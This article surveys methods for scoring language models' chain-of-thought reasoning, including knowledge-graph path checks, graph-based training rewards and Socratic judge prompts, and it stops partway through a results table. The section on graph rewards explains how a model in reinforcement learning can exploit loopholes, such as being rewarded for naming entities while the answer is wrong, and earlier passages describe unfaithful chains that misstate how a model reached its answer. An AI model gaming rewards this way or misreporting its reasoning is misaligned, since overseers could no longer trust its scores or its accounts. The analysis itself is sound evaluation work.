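# Scoring chain-of-thought reasoning with knowledge graphs, Socratic questioning, temporal logic and image descriptions

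## Chains of thought and what can be scored in them

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before giving an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. A model that gave only an answer wrote 27. With a worked example in the prompt, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, so the answer is 9. Large models solved more arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems this way, and current models write such chains without being prompted to.

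Developers mostly grade models by final-answer accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly regardless of the steps. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that this measure reveals little about how a model reached a particular answer, since a memorised item, a surface association and a real derivation can all lead to the same answer.

An answer can also be right by luck. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6 on top and the 6 below. The result is correct, but cancelling digits is not a valid operation, since it also turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2.

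How often a correct answer rests on flawed reasoning depends on the difficulty of the questions and on what counts as a bad step. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had reached correct answers to grade-school word problems and found that two had done so by coincidence. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a result from the benchmark ProcessBench in which the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems. Mang and colleagues tested stronger models on 32 questions and found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25. They had picked those questions because a smaller model's correct answers to them all rested on bad reasoning, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

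Newer models also write chains that contain errors but end in the right answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected solutions to hard physics questions from three frontier models of 2026. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained a reasoning error, defined as any false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier steps, whether or not the answer depended on it. A chain can contain such an error without its argument failing, so a score may measure one and not the other.

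### Truth, validity and soundness

A step is factually correct if what it asserts is true. Validity concerns the link between a step and what came before. A step is valid if it follows from its premises, meaning that the premises could not all be true while the conclusion was false. Validity does not depend on whether the premises are in fact true. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. A sound argument therefore always has a true conclusion, which validity alone does not guarantee.

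The argument "Sydney and Canberra are both in Australia, so Canberra is its capital" has a true premise and a true conclusion, but the conclusion does not follow. The same premise would equally support the false conclusion that Sydney is the capital. The argument "Australia's parliament sits in Sydney, and Australia's capital is the city where its parliament sits, so Sydney is its capital" is valid, because its conclusion follows from its premises, but unsound, because the parliament sits in Canberra. Someone who looks up each statement in an encyclopedia will accept the first argument and reject the second, while someone who checks only the inferences will do the reverse.

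Mathematical chains go wrong in both ways too. Mang and colleagues describe one pattern in which a model tries n² + n for n = 1, 2 and 3, gets an even number each time, and concludes that the result is always even. The conclusion is true, but three cases do not prove it. In another pattern, the model computes x = −5 where the right value is 5, but its final answer is still correct because the question asks only for the absolute value of x. The most common flaw in their sample, 34 of 131, was using an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x when x could be zero.

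A single step can be both ungrounded and invalid. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of a step that falsely claims Einstein died in 1965. If the question gives the year as 1955, the step contradicts the information supplied, which they call a failure of groundedness. If earlier steps put Einstein's birth in 1879 and his age at death at 76, the step is also invalid, because 1965 does not follow from them.

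Strict validity is hard for ordinary prose to meet because people and models leave out premises that any reader can supply. Anyone designing a score has to decide how much to allow for missing premises, and *ReCEval* (2023) accordingly pairs a strict entailment test with a looser measure.

### Path coherence, relevance and informativeness

Path coherence is a narrower test that comes from work with knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph is a database of facts stored as triples of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity. *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) matches every step of a chain to a triple and checks that each step starts from the entity where the last one ended. Asked for Justin Bieber's brother, a model might go from Justin Bieber to his father Jeremy ("child of") and from Jeremy to Jaxon Bieber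 ("father of"). Swapping the two triples leaves both facts true but breaks the path, because the first step then ends at Jaxon and the second starts at Justin.

A path can be coherent without being a valid argument. The two relations in those triples could also lead from Justin to a sister, or back to Justin himself. "Brother" follows only if Jaxon is male and is not Justin, and the path states neither premise.

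"Coherence" on its own has a less settled meaning. Lee and Hockenmaier use it to mean that earlier steps have supplied what the current one needs, so "Next, we add 42 to 16" is incoherent if nothing has explained where 42 came from. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean that a step follows logically from the preceding steps, which is close to validity.

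A step can also be true and valid without helping to reach the answer. In *MiCEval*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2024) count a reasoning step as relevant if it helps answer the question, and as informative if it adds something new instead of repeating earlier steps. In the cafeteria problem, saying that apples grow on trees is true but irrelevant, while repeating that 3 apples are left is relevant but uninformative.

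These softer properties have some connection with correct final answers. Do and colleagues had mathematics teachers label the steps of models' solutions to grade-school problems. Among solutions with at least one incorrect step, 52% reached the right final answer when every step was relevant and coherent by the study's definitions, compared with 24% of the rest. The comparison covers only about 50 solutions, and it shows an association, not that relevance or coherence produced the correct answers.

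### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is whether the written chain reflects how the model actually produced its answer. A chain could have every property described so far and still have played no part in that process. Nwadike and colleagues propose testing faithfulness by altering a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the final answer changes accordingly.

Faithfulness is independent of both truth and validity. A model that simplifies 16/64 by cancelling the sixes, and writes that it did so, has described its reasoning faithfully even though the arithmetic is bad. Another model might recall 1/4 from its training data and then write out a correct division of both numbers by 16. That chain would be sound but unfaithful, because the division had no influence on the answer. A reader cannot tell from the wording alone whether a chain is faithful.

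Researchers also use "faithful" for several other things. The most common meaning, according to Lee and Hockenmaier, is logical consistency with the question and the previous steps, which mixes groundedness with validity. Nguyen and colleagues call a chain faithful if it has no factual errors, is coherent and leads to the correct answer. Their test detects chains whose steps match linked facts in the graph all the way from question to answer. A model could write such a chain after recalling the answer from memory, so "graph-supported path" is a clearer name. In *MME-CoT* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning about images, faithfulness means step precision, the share of a chain's steps that are correct.

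The meaning of "valid" varies similarly. Nwadike and colleagues apply it to a chain whose steps are correct by the rules of their domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion, so the word covers both the truth of the steps and the inference between them. Two published "faithfulness" or "validity" scores may therefore measure unrelated things, and comparing them requires checking their definitions first.

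### Scoring with and without a reference solution

Reference-based scoring compares the chain with a reference solution, normally written by a person. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) includes a simple version in which experts count how many of the N reference steps the chain covers in order, starting from the first, and divide by N. A chain that covers only the first three of five steps scores 0.6.

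*SOCREVAL* (He, Zhang and Roth, 2023) raises two objections to references. Writing them takes a lot of skilled labour, and the reference may not be the only good solution. In the cafeteria problem, for example, suppose the reference first subtracts 20 from 23 and then adds 6. A model that first adds 6 to 23 and then subtracts 20 from 29 has also reasoned correctly, but it misses the first reference step, and a strict reading of the counting rule gives it 0 out of 2.

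A partial remedy is to write several reference solutions and keep the best match, as the experts in *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* did wherever a problem had more than one valid solution. If the references include the addition-first solution, the same chain scores 2 out of 2. This helps only when somebody has written down the solution that the chain follows, and each extra reference takes more work. These limits hardly matter for arithmetic with two operations, but a long proof or an open-ended question may have too many acceptable solutions to list.

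Reference-free scoring doesn't use a human-written solution, but it usually needs some other kind of help. He and colleagues point out that two early sets of reference-free metrics, ROSCOE and *ReCEval*, required a model fine-tuned on chains that people had written or annotated. Their own method needs only one example to fix the format and a judge model, which is a language model prompted to grade another model's chain. Nguyen and colleagues use a knowledge graph and the correct answer for their pass-or-fail test. They also have a finer score, which requires a reference path because it measures how far a chain departs from that path. These substitutes for a human-written solution limit the score, since a graph may lack the relevant fact and a judge model may be unable to solve the problem it is grading.

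### Somers' D

Researchers usually test a metric by comparing it with human ratings of the same chains. The measure that He and colleagues use is Somers' D, a rank correlation. It equals 1 when the metric puts the chains in the same order as the humans do, about 0 when the two orders are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other. With X for the human score and Y for the metric's score, the definition is

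D(Y|X) = τ(X,Y) / τ(X,X),

where τ is Kendall's rank correlation: the number of pairs of chains on which two rankings agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the number of all pairs. Comparing the human ranking with itself, as the denominator does, gives the share of pairs that the humans did not tie. The formula therefore reduces to agreeing pairs minus disagreeing pairs, divided by the pairs that the humans ranked apart.

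Suppose humans rank four chains, A to D, as 1, 2, 3, 4 and the metric ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4. Four chains make six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. The metric and the humans order every pair the same way except BC. With five agreements and one disagreement, D = (5 − 1)/6 = 4/6 = 0.67.

The order of X and Y matters when there are ties. If the metric gives B and C the same score, that pair adds nothing to the numerator but stays in the denominator, so D = 5/6 = 0.83. If the humans tie B and C instead, the pair drops out of both, so D = 5/5 = 1 however the metric ranks those two. A metric therefore scores lower for tying chains that people rated differently, but not for separating chains they rated equal.

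D uses only the order of the scores. A metric that scores every chain between 0.90 and 0.95 can still reach a D of 1, so a high D does not show where to set a pass mark. D also depends on what the humans rated. He and colleagues compare their scores with human ratings of overall quality, so close agreement does not establish that a metric catches invalid steps in particular.

### Four methods

Nguyen and colleagues use a knowledge graph to check whether the facts in a chain are true and linked. The method of He and colleagues prompts a judge model with strategies borrowed from Socratic questioning, such as having it answer the question itself before grading the chain. For chains about images, Zhou and colleagues separate description steps, which report what is visible, from reasoning steps, which infer something beyond it, and score each kind by its own criteria.

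*Temporalizing Confidence* (Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues, 2025) uses stepwise confidence, a number from 0 to 1 for how sure the model is at each step. It tests how that number changes along the chain using signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating how a quantity should behave over time. The goal is calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often answers are right. The temporal-logic test does not examine the content of the steps.

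| Method | Input | Output | Property it aims at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-graph matching (Nguyen and colleagues) | Question, correct answer, chain in a structured format, knowledge graph | Whether the chain is a graph-supported path; distance from a reference path | Factual correctness, path coherence and a correct final answer |
| Socratic judging (He and colleagues) | Question, the model's explanation and answer, one example of the grading format | Written analysis and a score from 1 to 5 | Overall quality, with no property scored separately |
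| Temporal logic on confidence (Mao and colleagues) | Confidence at each step, a formula and its thresholds | Confidence score from 0 to 1 | Calibration |
| Description and reasoning scores (Zhou and colleagues) | Image, question, chain | Correctness scores from 0 to 1 for steps and for the whole chain | Accuracy and relevance of descriptions; logical correctness, relevance and informativeness of inferences |

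## Checking a chain's facts against a knowledge graph

Because a knowledge graph stores facts as triples, a program can look them up without interpreting prose. Freebase, the open graph that Nguyen and colleagues used, holds about 126 million triples, which connect 88 million entities (people, places, works and other things) through some 20,000 types of relation. One triple links Greece to the Greek language through the relation "location.country.languages_spoken". Answering the question "People from the country that contains Corfu speak what language?" takes a path of two triples, from Corfu to Greece and from Greece to Greek. Each triple in the path is a "hop", and a question that needs two or more hops is a multi-hop question.

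Multi-hop questions suit automatic checking because the question and answer fix the two ends of a path, and the graph supplies the links between them. Nguyen and colleagues took their questions from Complex WebQuestions (CWQ) and GrailQA, two collections written for Freebase that pair each question with a formal database query. They used the queries to extract the triples relevant to each question, then traced reference paths from an entity in the question to an answer. They checked models' chains against the combined triples rather than all of Freebase, so a true step has no proper match if its fact is outside those triples.

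### From written steps to a path

The method needs chains in a fixed format so that a program can split them into steps. The prompt therefore includes five worked examples that have numbered steps and end with "So the answer is". The program sets aside responses in any other format, along with those containing words such as "sorry", "unknown" or "cannot", which it treats as refusals to answer.

For each step, the program looks for the single triple that fits it best. It writes every triple out as a rough sentence, such as "Justin Bieber child_of Jeremy Bieber". Sentence-BERT, a language model for comparing sentences, then converts the triples and the step into vectors, which are lists of numbers that point in similar directions when two sentences have similar meanings. The similarity τ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way and about 0 when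 they are unrelated. The program keeps the ten triples with the highest similarity and gives each a combined score:

score = (τ + h + t) / 3

Here h and t measure, from 0 to 1, how closely the step's text matches the names of the triple's head and tail entities. The triple with the highest combined score represents the step from then on.

The resulting path has to pass three tests. Every triple must score at least 0.7; otherwise, the chain has a factual error. Each triple must also start from the entity where the previous one ended, and the final answer must match the reference answer.

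In the paper's example about Justin Bieber's brother, one chain passes because it goes from Justin to his father, Jeremy, and then to Jaxon. A second chain, meant to show a factual error, names James Brown as the father and Teddy Brown as the brother. A third starts correctly with Jeremy, then says "Jaxon Bieber was born in Canada" and names Jaxon as the brother. The answer is right, but no step connects Jeremy to Jaxon. The last chain says that Jeremy lives in Canada and concludes that Justin is Canadian, which does not answer the question.

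Nguyen and colleagues also report an edit distance, the smallest number of steps that must be added or removed to turn the retrieved path into a reference path. A two-step chain with one wrong triple has a distance of 2, because the wrong triple must be removed and the missing one added. If a question has several reference paths, the distance is measured to the closest one. The example graph also connects Justin to Jaxon through his stepmother Erin. A chain through Erin can pass all three tests, but if the only reference path runs through Jeremy, its edit distance is 4. The published distances range from about 53 to 95. They must be on a percentage scale, since most of the reference paths have only two steps.

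The pseudocode in the appendix of Nguyen and colleagues' paper contains errors, so the paper's prose is a better guide for rebuilding the method. The pseudocode compares the threshold with τ alone instead of the combined score. A misplaced "continue" makes the program skip the path-coherence test for every step that passes the factual test. The edit-distance routine starts its running minimum at 0, so no positive distance can replace it.

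### Wrong relations and wrong names

The combined score gives two thirds of its weight to names. If a step names both entities exactly, h and t are both 1, and the step passes when (τ + 2)/3 ≥ 0.7, which means τ ≥ 0.1. The step "Justin Bieber is the father of Jeremy Bieber" reverses the relationship but shares both names with the true triple "Justin Bieber child_of Jeremy Bieber", so its similarity τ will almost certainly exceed 0.1. The program then accepts the step and replaces it with the true triple. If the next step correctly gives Jeremy as Jaxon's father, the whole chain passes with the answer "Jaxon", even though the original chain implies that Jaxon is Justin's grandson.

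No later test catches this mistake. The full procedure in the appendix checks only the score, the link between triples and the answer, so the relation matters only through its effect on τ. Edit distance doesn't help either, because it compares the retrieved triples with the reference path, not with the step's own wording. The direction of a relation is also unreliable in the reference paths. The path for the Corfu question runs from Corfu to Greece through "administrative_divisions", which, read literally, makes Greece a division of Corfu.

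One of the paper's case studies contains a mismatched relation that passed the check. The question was where the main artist of a Rihanna concert tour grew up, and the model wrote that Rihanna was raised in Barbados. The program matched this step to a triple giving her nationality, which does not establish where she grew up, yet the paper lists the reasoning as correct.

A step with a wrong name can still pass, though less easily. When one name matches exactly, the condition becomes τ ≥ 1.1 − t, where t is now the match for the other name. Nguyen and colleagues measure this match with a "partial ratio", which compares the shorter string with every stretch of the same length in the longer one and keeps the best result (py_stringmatching documentation, *Partial Ratio*). Unrelated names usually share a few letters, so the match is seldom 0. The table below applies the published formula to four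 cases.

| Step | Triple | Match for the tail's name | Similarity needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justin Bieber is the father of Jeremy Bieber | Justin Bieber, child of, Jeremy Bieber | 1 | 0.10 |
| Justin Bieber is the child of James Brown | Justin Bieber, child of, Jeremy Bieber | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Helen Keller died in Connecticut, USA | Helen Keller, place of death, Easton | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| Any step that shares no letters with the tail's name | Any triple | 0 | 1.10, which is impossible |

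The paper uses the James Brown step to illustrate a factual error. The step never mentions Jeremy Bieber, but "Justin Bieber" matches 8 of the 13 characters in his name, counting the space. A similarity of 0.48 would therefore be enough for this false step to pass, though the chain would still fail on its final answer. The same problem can also occur with families, sports teams and places, which often share parts of their names.

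The Helen Keller step comes from another of the paper's case studies. It scored 0.57 and failed, but Easton is a town in Connecticut, so the step is true, just less specific than the triple. Raising the threshold would stop more false steps but also reject more true ones like this. Matching the entities first and then comparing the relations separately would work better.

### Whether models recognise a good path

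Before scoring chains that models had written, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the models could tell good paths from bad ones. They showed each model a question, its correct answer and a path, and asked whether the path was a valid way to reach the answer. Some paths were reference paths. The researchers had corrupted the others in one of three ways: replacing entities at random, shuffling the order of the triples, or substituting a path from a different question.

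Without worked examples in the prompt, six models from 2023 scored between 75% and 93% on CWQ. The overall score is the average over four classes, and the correct answer is "no" in three of them, so a model that always said "no" would score 75%. LLaMA2, with 70 billion parameters, scored 78% but accepted only 19% of the valid paths. The smaller Qwen model scored just under 75% because it said "yes" too often. It accepted 95% of the valid paths but rejected only 48% of those taken from other questions.

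The paper concludes that models found shuffled paths harder to spot than the other flaws. This holds for four of the six models, but average accuracy was about 87% for both shuffled paths and paths from other questions, compared with 99% for paths with replaced entities. Models were least accurate on valid paths, at 68%. The evidence that models struggle with order is stronger when the prompt includes worked examples and the models reason before answering. Accuracy then fell to 56% on shuffled paths, compared with 78% on paths from other questions.

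Nguyen and colleagues take the results as evidence that models know enough to reason well, but high accuracy on this test is weak evidence that a model knows the facts, because it could pass much of the test by comparing names. Shuffling breaks the match between the end of one triple and the start of the next, and the fuller version of the prompt explains that these should match. A path from another question usually ends at something other than the answer shown. Replacing an entity can break the match between triples or the match with the answer.

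### Answers and paths in generated chains

In the main experiment, the models wrote their own chains for 1,421 questions from CWQ and 1,813 from GrailQA. The table gives the results for the basic prompt with five worked examples. Both scores are F1 scores, which average the success rate among usable responses with the success rate among all responses, so refusals and badly formatted chains lower a model's score.

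| Model | Parameters | CWQ answer | CWQ reasoning | Gap | GrailQA answer | GrailQA reasoning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7B | 36.45 | 25.18 | 11.27 | 16.35 | 2.12 | 14.23 |
| Qwen | 7B | 32.52 | 19.38 | 13.14 | 13.35 | 1.63 | 11.72 |
| Qwen | 14B | 40.39 | 27.38 | 13.01 | 18.83 | 2.13 | 16.70 |
| Vicuna | 33B | 44.50 | 15.92 | 28.58 | 18.26 | 0.95 | 17.31 |
| LLaMA2 | 70B | 49.80 | 33.98 | 15.82 | 22.05 | 2.88 | 19.17 |
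| ChatGPT | 175B (unconfirmed) | 49.85 | 37.13 | 12.72 | 23.69 | 4.17 | 19.52 |

The average gap between the answer and reasoning scores was 15.76 points on CWQ and 16.44 on GrailQA. Current models are far stronger than the models tested, so these numbers are now mainly of historical interest. How Nguyen and colleagues interpreted them still matters, because anyone who compares answer scores with path scores will face the same difficulties.

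The gap is the difference between two totals, so it does not directly count the correct answers that rest on bad paths. If 30 of 100 chains have a right answer and a bad path, and 10 have a wrong answer and a good path, the gap is 20 points rather than 30. The pseudocode rules out chains with a wrong answer and a good path by requiring a correct answer, but the paper's case studies include one. The Rihanna chain's answer, "Barbados", counted as wrong because the reference answer was Saint Michael Parish. Cross-tabulating answers against paths for each question would give a direct count.

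Matching errors, by contrast, can make the gap look larger than it is. To check the program, two doctoral students labelled 100 of ChatGPT's responses to CWQ questions. The program's F1 score against their labels was 89 for good chains and 91 for bad ones. The detailed rates imply that the students labelled about 50 chains good, and that the program rejected about 8 of these and accepted about 2 of the bad ones. If the same error rates held for all of ChatGPT's responses on CWQ, its reasoning score would rise from 37 to about 42, and the gap would shrink from nearly 13 points to about 8. This correction is rough and based on a small sample, but it suggests that matching errors could account for a substantial part of the gap.

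The students also worked from the same reference paths as the program. They had to mark a chain as wrong if it used an entity or relation outside those paths, so they would have rejected a good chain that followed an unlisted path. Their agreement with the program shows that it applies the reference paths fairly consistently, but is weaker evidence that those paths capture all good reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues also report that the gap grows with model size, and suggest that larger models may know the answer without reasoning. The gap rises on GrailQA, from 12–14 points for the smallest models to almost 20 for ChatGPT, but there is no clear pattern on CWQ. There, ChatGPT's gap is smaller than that of either Qwen model, and Vicuna, which is in the middle of the size range, has the largest gap.

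A simpler explanation for the trend on GrailQA is that all the reasoning scores there are below 5, so the gap is close to the answer score and grows with it. Dividing the reasoning score by the answer score instead puts ChatGPT first on both collections, with ratios of 0.74 on CWQ and 0.18 on GrailQA. The six models also differ in training and developer, so even a consistent trend would not isolate the effect of size.

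Reasoning scores of 1% to 4% on GrailQA may reflect the matching as much as the models. The students checked no GrailQA responses, so the program's error rate there is unknown. The paper reports more broken links on GrailQA than on CWQ, but factual errors were the most common type of error on both. The order of the tests favours finding more factual errors, because the program records a broken link only when every step has passed the factual test.

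Two changes to the prompt raised the scores. The first added a plan to each worked example, listing the relations to follow, and raised Vicuna's reasoning score on CWQ from 16 to 20. The second used self-consistency, which normally means sampling several chains and taking a majority vote on the answer. Nguyen and colleagues instead sampled four responses and reported the best performance among them, so part of that improvement could come from having four attempts.

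### Missing facts and arguments that are not paths

The method assumes that the graph is complete, which Nguyen and colleagues list among its limitations. If a fact is missing, a true step either fails the check or matches some other triple. Freebase also stopped receiving updates in 2015, so the method can penalize a model for correctly stating a newer fact about an office-holder or a sports champion.

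The questions themselves can be faulty. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked samples from 16 question sets written for knowledge graphs. They judged 49% of 300 sampled CWQ items correct, and 30% of 60 from GrailQA. The GrailQA figure has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, and the samples did not come specifically from the multi-hop questions in the earlier study. Even so, error rates this high make it hard to treat either an answer score or a path score as a measure of the model alone.

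Some of the errors that Zhang and colleagues found were plain mistakes, such as "2005" as the answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis. Others were answers that had gone out of date, such as Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as the current president of Peru. Both examples come from WebQSP, the dataset that CWQ builds on. A wrong reference answer harms a path score in two ways, because it determines both the answer the chain has to reach and the end of the reference path.

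Many ordinary arguments also fit poorly into a single path. A question with two conditions needs two branches that meet at the answer, which the path-coherence test cannot represent. One of the five worked examples in the prompt is a question about which country borders Bolivia and has an army above a certain size. Its steps are that Bolivia is in South America and that Bolivia borders several countries, including Brazil. Both steps start from Bolivia, so the example fails the test. Another example, which lists the two members of the group Mary Mary, fails for the same reason. Models that copied these examples faithfully would have scored lower as a result.

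The rule of one triple per step also loses a fact when a sentence states two, and produces a duplicate triple when two sentences state the same fact. In one case study, a model was asked for the currency of the country that once used the Brazilian cruzado. It said twice, in different words, that Brazil had used the cruzado, and then answered "Brazilian real". The repeated triple broke the path, so the chain failed. This chain deserved to fail because no step had said that Brazil uses the real, but a chain that repeated itself and then supplied the missing fact would break at the same place. The three steps in the Corfu case study contain a similar repetition, yet the path printed in the paper has only two triples and is accepted, so it is unclear how the program handles repetition.

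The method cannot check mathematics, since a graph does not store the result of every possible calculation. It also ignores the reasons given in a step. "Justin Bieber is a singer, so his father is Jeremy Bieber" would pass because it contains both names, although being a singer has no bearing on who his father is. A graph-supported path shows that the right entities are connected in the right order. Checking whether each step follows from the earlier ones requires a separate test, such as translating the steps into formal logic.

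### Graph-based rewards for training

Researchers also use knowledge graphs to train models, and several projects since late 2025 have done so in medicine. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A weakness in the score then matters more, because the model can learn to exploit it.

Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, generated multiple-choice questions from paths in a medical graph and rewarded chains that mentioned the entities on those paths. Their path reward is

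R = min(1.2 × coverage + 0.3 × I, 1.5),

where coverage is the share of the path's entities that the chain mentions, and I is 1 if it mentions at least two of them and 0 otherwise. A further factor lowers the reward for repetitive text. For a path with three entities, a chain that names two of them earns 1.2 × 2/3 + 0.3 = 1.1, and one that names all three earns the full 1.5. The formula takes no account of relations or order, so it is looser than the test of Nguyen and colleagues. A chain could put the three entities in any order, with any relations between them, and still earn 1.5.

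The answer earns a separate reward of 0.1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. When the two rewards are added, a wrong answer can score higher than a right one. A wrong answer whose chain names every entity gets −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, while a right answer whose chain names none gets 0.1. Kansal and Jha generated two responses per question during this stage of training, so if a question produced these two, training would favour the wrong answer.

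*Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) and *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) close this loophole by giving the path reward only when the answer is correct. As a result, a chain that follows the right path but ends in a wrong answer gets no path reward for its correct steps. Both versions still reward the mention of entities, so a chain with a correct answer can get the path reward even if it states false relations.

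Kansal and Jha's training improved accuracy on 3,675 questions from the same medical graph. After training on worked solutions alone, their 8-billion-parameter model answered 70.86% correctly. Reinforcement learning with only the answer reward raised this to 79.54%, and adding the path reward raised it to 82.20%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the answer reward, while the path reward added 2.66 points. A 14-billion-parameter model reached 83.62% with both rewards, compared with 75.95% without reinforcement learning.

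These scores all measure final-answer accuracy, and a higher score does not establish that the chains improved. One sample chain, which the paper presents as successful reasoning, concerns a 17-year-old cancer patient who may need anabolic steroids. The model correctly concludes that the risk to a pregnancy, and so the need for contraception, matters most. But it also describes her as "not yet of childbearing age", which is false and undercuts the conclusion. A reward that only counts entity names does not penalise this error.

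### Checking relations, branches and evidence

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Lung-R1*, tested relations directly. They built a graph of lung disease with 59,038 entities, 164,308 links and 112 types of relation, and used it to train models that diagnose patients from medical records. One part of their reward extracts the medical claims in a chain and checks each of them against the graph:

(supported claims + 0.5 × partly supported claims) / all claims

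A chain with two supported claims, one partly supported and one unsupported scores 2.5/4 = 0.625. Another part of the score measures the share of graph steps in the response with a valid relation type and the right direction. This would penalise a chain that confused a drug's use with a reason to avoid it, an error that a count of entity names would miss. A third part scores the diagnosis.

The claim score is the proportion of a chain's claims that are supported, so a chain with a single, supported claim scores 1 even if the diagnosis needed five. Kansal and Jha's coverage score has the opposite weakness because it penalises omissions but not false additions. A score that combined the two would be harder to exploit.

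The 14-billion-parameter version of Lung-R1 scored 4.36 out of 5 for diagnosis, 0.15 points ahead of the best competing system, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the graph reward, because Lung-R1 also trained on thousands of lung cases and worked solutions. The graph itself is also somewhat uncertain. Zeng and colleagues found that agreement between annotators labelling the source material was 88.2% for entities and 83.8% for relations.

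*MedCEG* (2025) can handle arguments with more than one branch. Its reward compares the graph of a medical chain with a reference graph, and one component measures the share of the reference that the chain covers in a single connected piece. If the reference has five triples and the chain's largest connected group contains three of them, this component is 3/5 = 0.6. With this measure, the Bolivia example would not fail just because both of its steps start from the same country. This component ignores the direction of the links, so other parts of the reward have to detect reversed relations.

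Other researchers have replaced the fixed graph with evidence gathered for each question. In *SAFE* (2026), a second model checks each step as the first model writes it. The step has to agree with the supplied passages and correspond to a single triple that they support. If it fails, the checking model explains the problem and the first model revises the step before continuing. This avoids relying on an outdated database, but each step is still limited to one triple, and the method depends on the checking model's judgement.

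Checking reasoning against retrieved evidence also helps to locate an error. *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (2026) applies this check to search agents, models that look up information over several steps. It distinguishes cases where the agent never found or failed to use the evidence from cases where the evidence contradicts or doesn't support the reasoning. These cases need different fixes, but a single label of "factual error" would merge them. As in the older experiments on Freebase, an answer that exactly matched the reference did not guarantee that the evidence supported the reasoning.

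Models can also build the graph themselves. For *MedPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that grade the steps of medical reasoning, three models from different companies independently extracted triples from written reasoning, and a vote combined their results. This method can cover subjects that have no curated graph. The vote can remove an error that only one model makes, but it helps little when all three misread a passage in the same way.

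## Having a language model judge a chain by Socratic questioning

Because a judge model reads the chain as ordinary prose, it can try to check the arithmetic and the reasons given in a step, which a knowledge graph cannot do. It needs only a prompt, but its verdict is also model output and can go wrong in the same ways as the chain. SocREval, a method by He and colleagues, tries to make the verdict more reliable by borrowing from the Socratic method, in which a teacher asks questions to draw out and test a person's beliefs.

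*Prompting Large Language Models With the Socratic Method* (Chang, 2023) introduced the idea of using Socratic questioning in prompts. It lists ten Socratic strategies and turns several of them into prompts for GPT-3, including CRIT (Critical Reading Inquisitive Template), a procedure for evaluating articles. The model identifies an article's conclusion and the reasons for it, then rates each reason from 1 to 10 for how strongly it supports the conclusion and how credible its source is. After doing the same for counterarguments, it combines the ratings into a weighted score. If a reason rests on a claim from another document, CRIT evaluates that document too.

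SocREval is simpler. It combines three of the ten strategies (definition, maieutics and dialectic) in a single prompt rather than a series of questions, and the judge gives one score for the whole chain.

### Three strategies in one prompt

With the plain prompt, the judge assesses whether a response answers the question "in a well-justified manner" and scores it from 1, for "incomprehensible and wrong", to 5, for "clear and correct". For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, the worked example that sets the format is about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The chain, which scores 5, adds 3 and 4 to get 7 eggs used, subtracts 7 from 16 to get 9 for sale, and multiplies 9 by $2 to get $18.

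Each strategy changes the instructions, and two of them also change what the judge writes before the score.

| Strategy | Role in the Socratic method | Addition to the prompt | Output for the duck-egg problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | The score, 5 |
| Definition | Clarifying key terms | A reminder to consider both the explanation and the answer | The score, 5 |
| Maieutics | Bringing out what a person already knows | An instruction to analyse the response before scoring it | A comment that the chain counts, subtracts and multiplies correctly, then the score |
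| Dialectic | Exploring opposing views | An instruction to answer the question first and take that answer into account | The judge's own solution, ending in $18, then the score |
| All three | – | All of the above | The judge's own solution, the analysis, then the score |

The order matters because a language model writes from left to right, so the score can draw on any text before it. Maieutics is in effect chain-of-thought prompting for the judge. Definition adds little, since it does not explain what "well-justified" means or distinguish validity from truth.

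Dialectic gives the judge something to compare the chain with. In one test problem, Peter has $42 and spends $7 on a ticket and $7 on popcorn each time he goes to the movies. The chain's answer was that he could go four times, and plain GPT-4 rated the chain 5. With the dialectic prompt, the judge first worked out that 42/14 = 3 and then rated the chain 2, the same as the human rating.

Comparing answers is less useful when a chain gets the right answer by a bad step. In the duck-egg problem, a chain that added the $2 price to the 7 eggs used would also get 9, and then $18.

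### Agreement with human ratings

He and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to judge 756 chains written by models of the GPT-3 family. Experts had already rated the chains for ROSCOE, an earlier set of metrics. The chains came from four datasets: 200 from GSM8K, 151 from e-SNLI (whether a description supports a statement), 210 from DROP (questions about passages that often require counting or comparing) and 195 from Cosmos QA (commonsense questions about short texts). The table gives the Somers' D correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' ratings of overall quality.

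| Prompt | GSM8K | e-SNLI | DROP | Cosmos QA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
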